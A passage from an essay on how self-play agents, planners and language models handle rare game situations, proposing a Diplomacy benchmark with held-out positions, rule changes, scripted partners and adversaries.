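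Even a complete program can't predict that a partner will hold a grudge or use an impossible order as a signal.

### What language models can do in unfamiliar games

Language models without a separate planner have the best results with rules that nobody has written down, since the leading models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But that benchmark tests new rules more than rare ones, because a player can't finish a level without encountering the rules that its solution depends on. The scores don't show whether a model would discover or remember a rule that matters in one game out of 40.

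Even familiar games produce rare positions. Chess players soon reach positions that no recorded game contains, where a model that knows the rules and the usual openings still has to calculate. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol played Black against the chess engine Stockfish, set to level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20. The model chose every move itself. Its eleventh move, with the queen, lost a pawn and then a knight, and it later lost the game.

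In a later game at the same level, a chess engine that the model had written chose every move and won by checkmate on move 42. The two games were picked to illustrate a change, and the model did very little reasoning before its queen move, so they don't show how well it could have played without the engine. They do suggest that a language model might cope with unusual positions by writing a search program and letting it calculate. However, the model's program may omit a rule, as any programmer's game code may.

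Language models could have an advantage with unusual partners, because their training text describes many kinds of people. The ARC-AGI-3 games can't test this, since they have no other players. In Diplomacy, some models from 2025 responded badly to threats and fake commands, and it is unclear how much better current models would do.

### A test for all five approaches

None of these studies gave the same rare situations to every approach. No-press Diplomacy would be a good place to do so, because it has a large collection of human games and a correct program for the rules. Researchers would prepare three sets of tests and keep them from everyone who was building an agent:

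- The positions would include some that people reach but self-play agents seldom do, and some that self-play agents reach but people seldom do. Otherwise the choice of positions would favour one kind of training.
- A change to the rules would affect about one random game in 50. Every agent would receive it in writing shortly before the test, so an anchored planner would have to use human habits formed under the old rules.
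- The partners would follow scripts. One might retaliate for the rest of the game after a single attack, and another might use impossible orders as signals.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal compute. A self-play agent uses most of its compute to train for one game, while a language model's pretraining serves many other purposes. Researchers could set one compute limit for training on Diplomacy and another for each move, and report pretraining compute separately. Each agent would face an adversary trained with 5% of the compute used to train that agent, since the attacks on KataGo exposed weaknesses that ordinary opponents had never found.

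The main measure would be the drop in each agent's score from its ordinary games, so that a weak agent wouldn't look fragile just because it lost often. If scores varied as much as in Diplodocus's tournament, each agent would need to play about 1,000 ordinary games and another 1,000 in each set of tests to give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two agents' drops. Five agents would play about 20,000 games, not counting those against adversaries, which is feasible because no people have to take part. The partner tests would still need a smaller follow-up with people, who may behave in ways that nobody thought to script.
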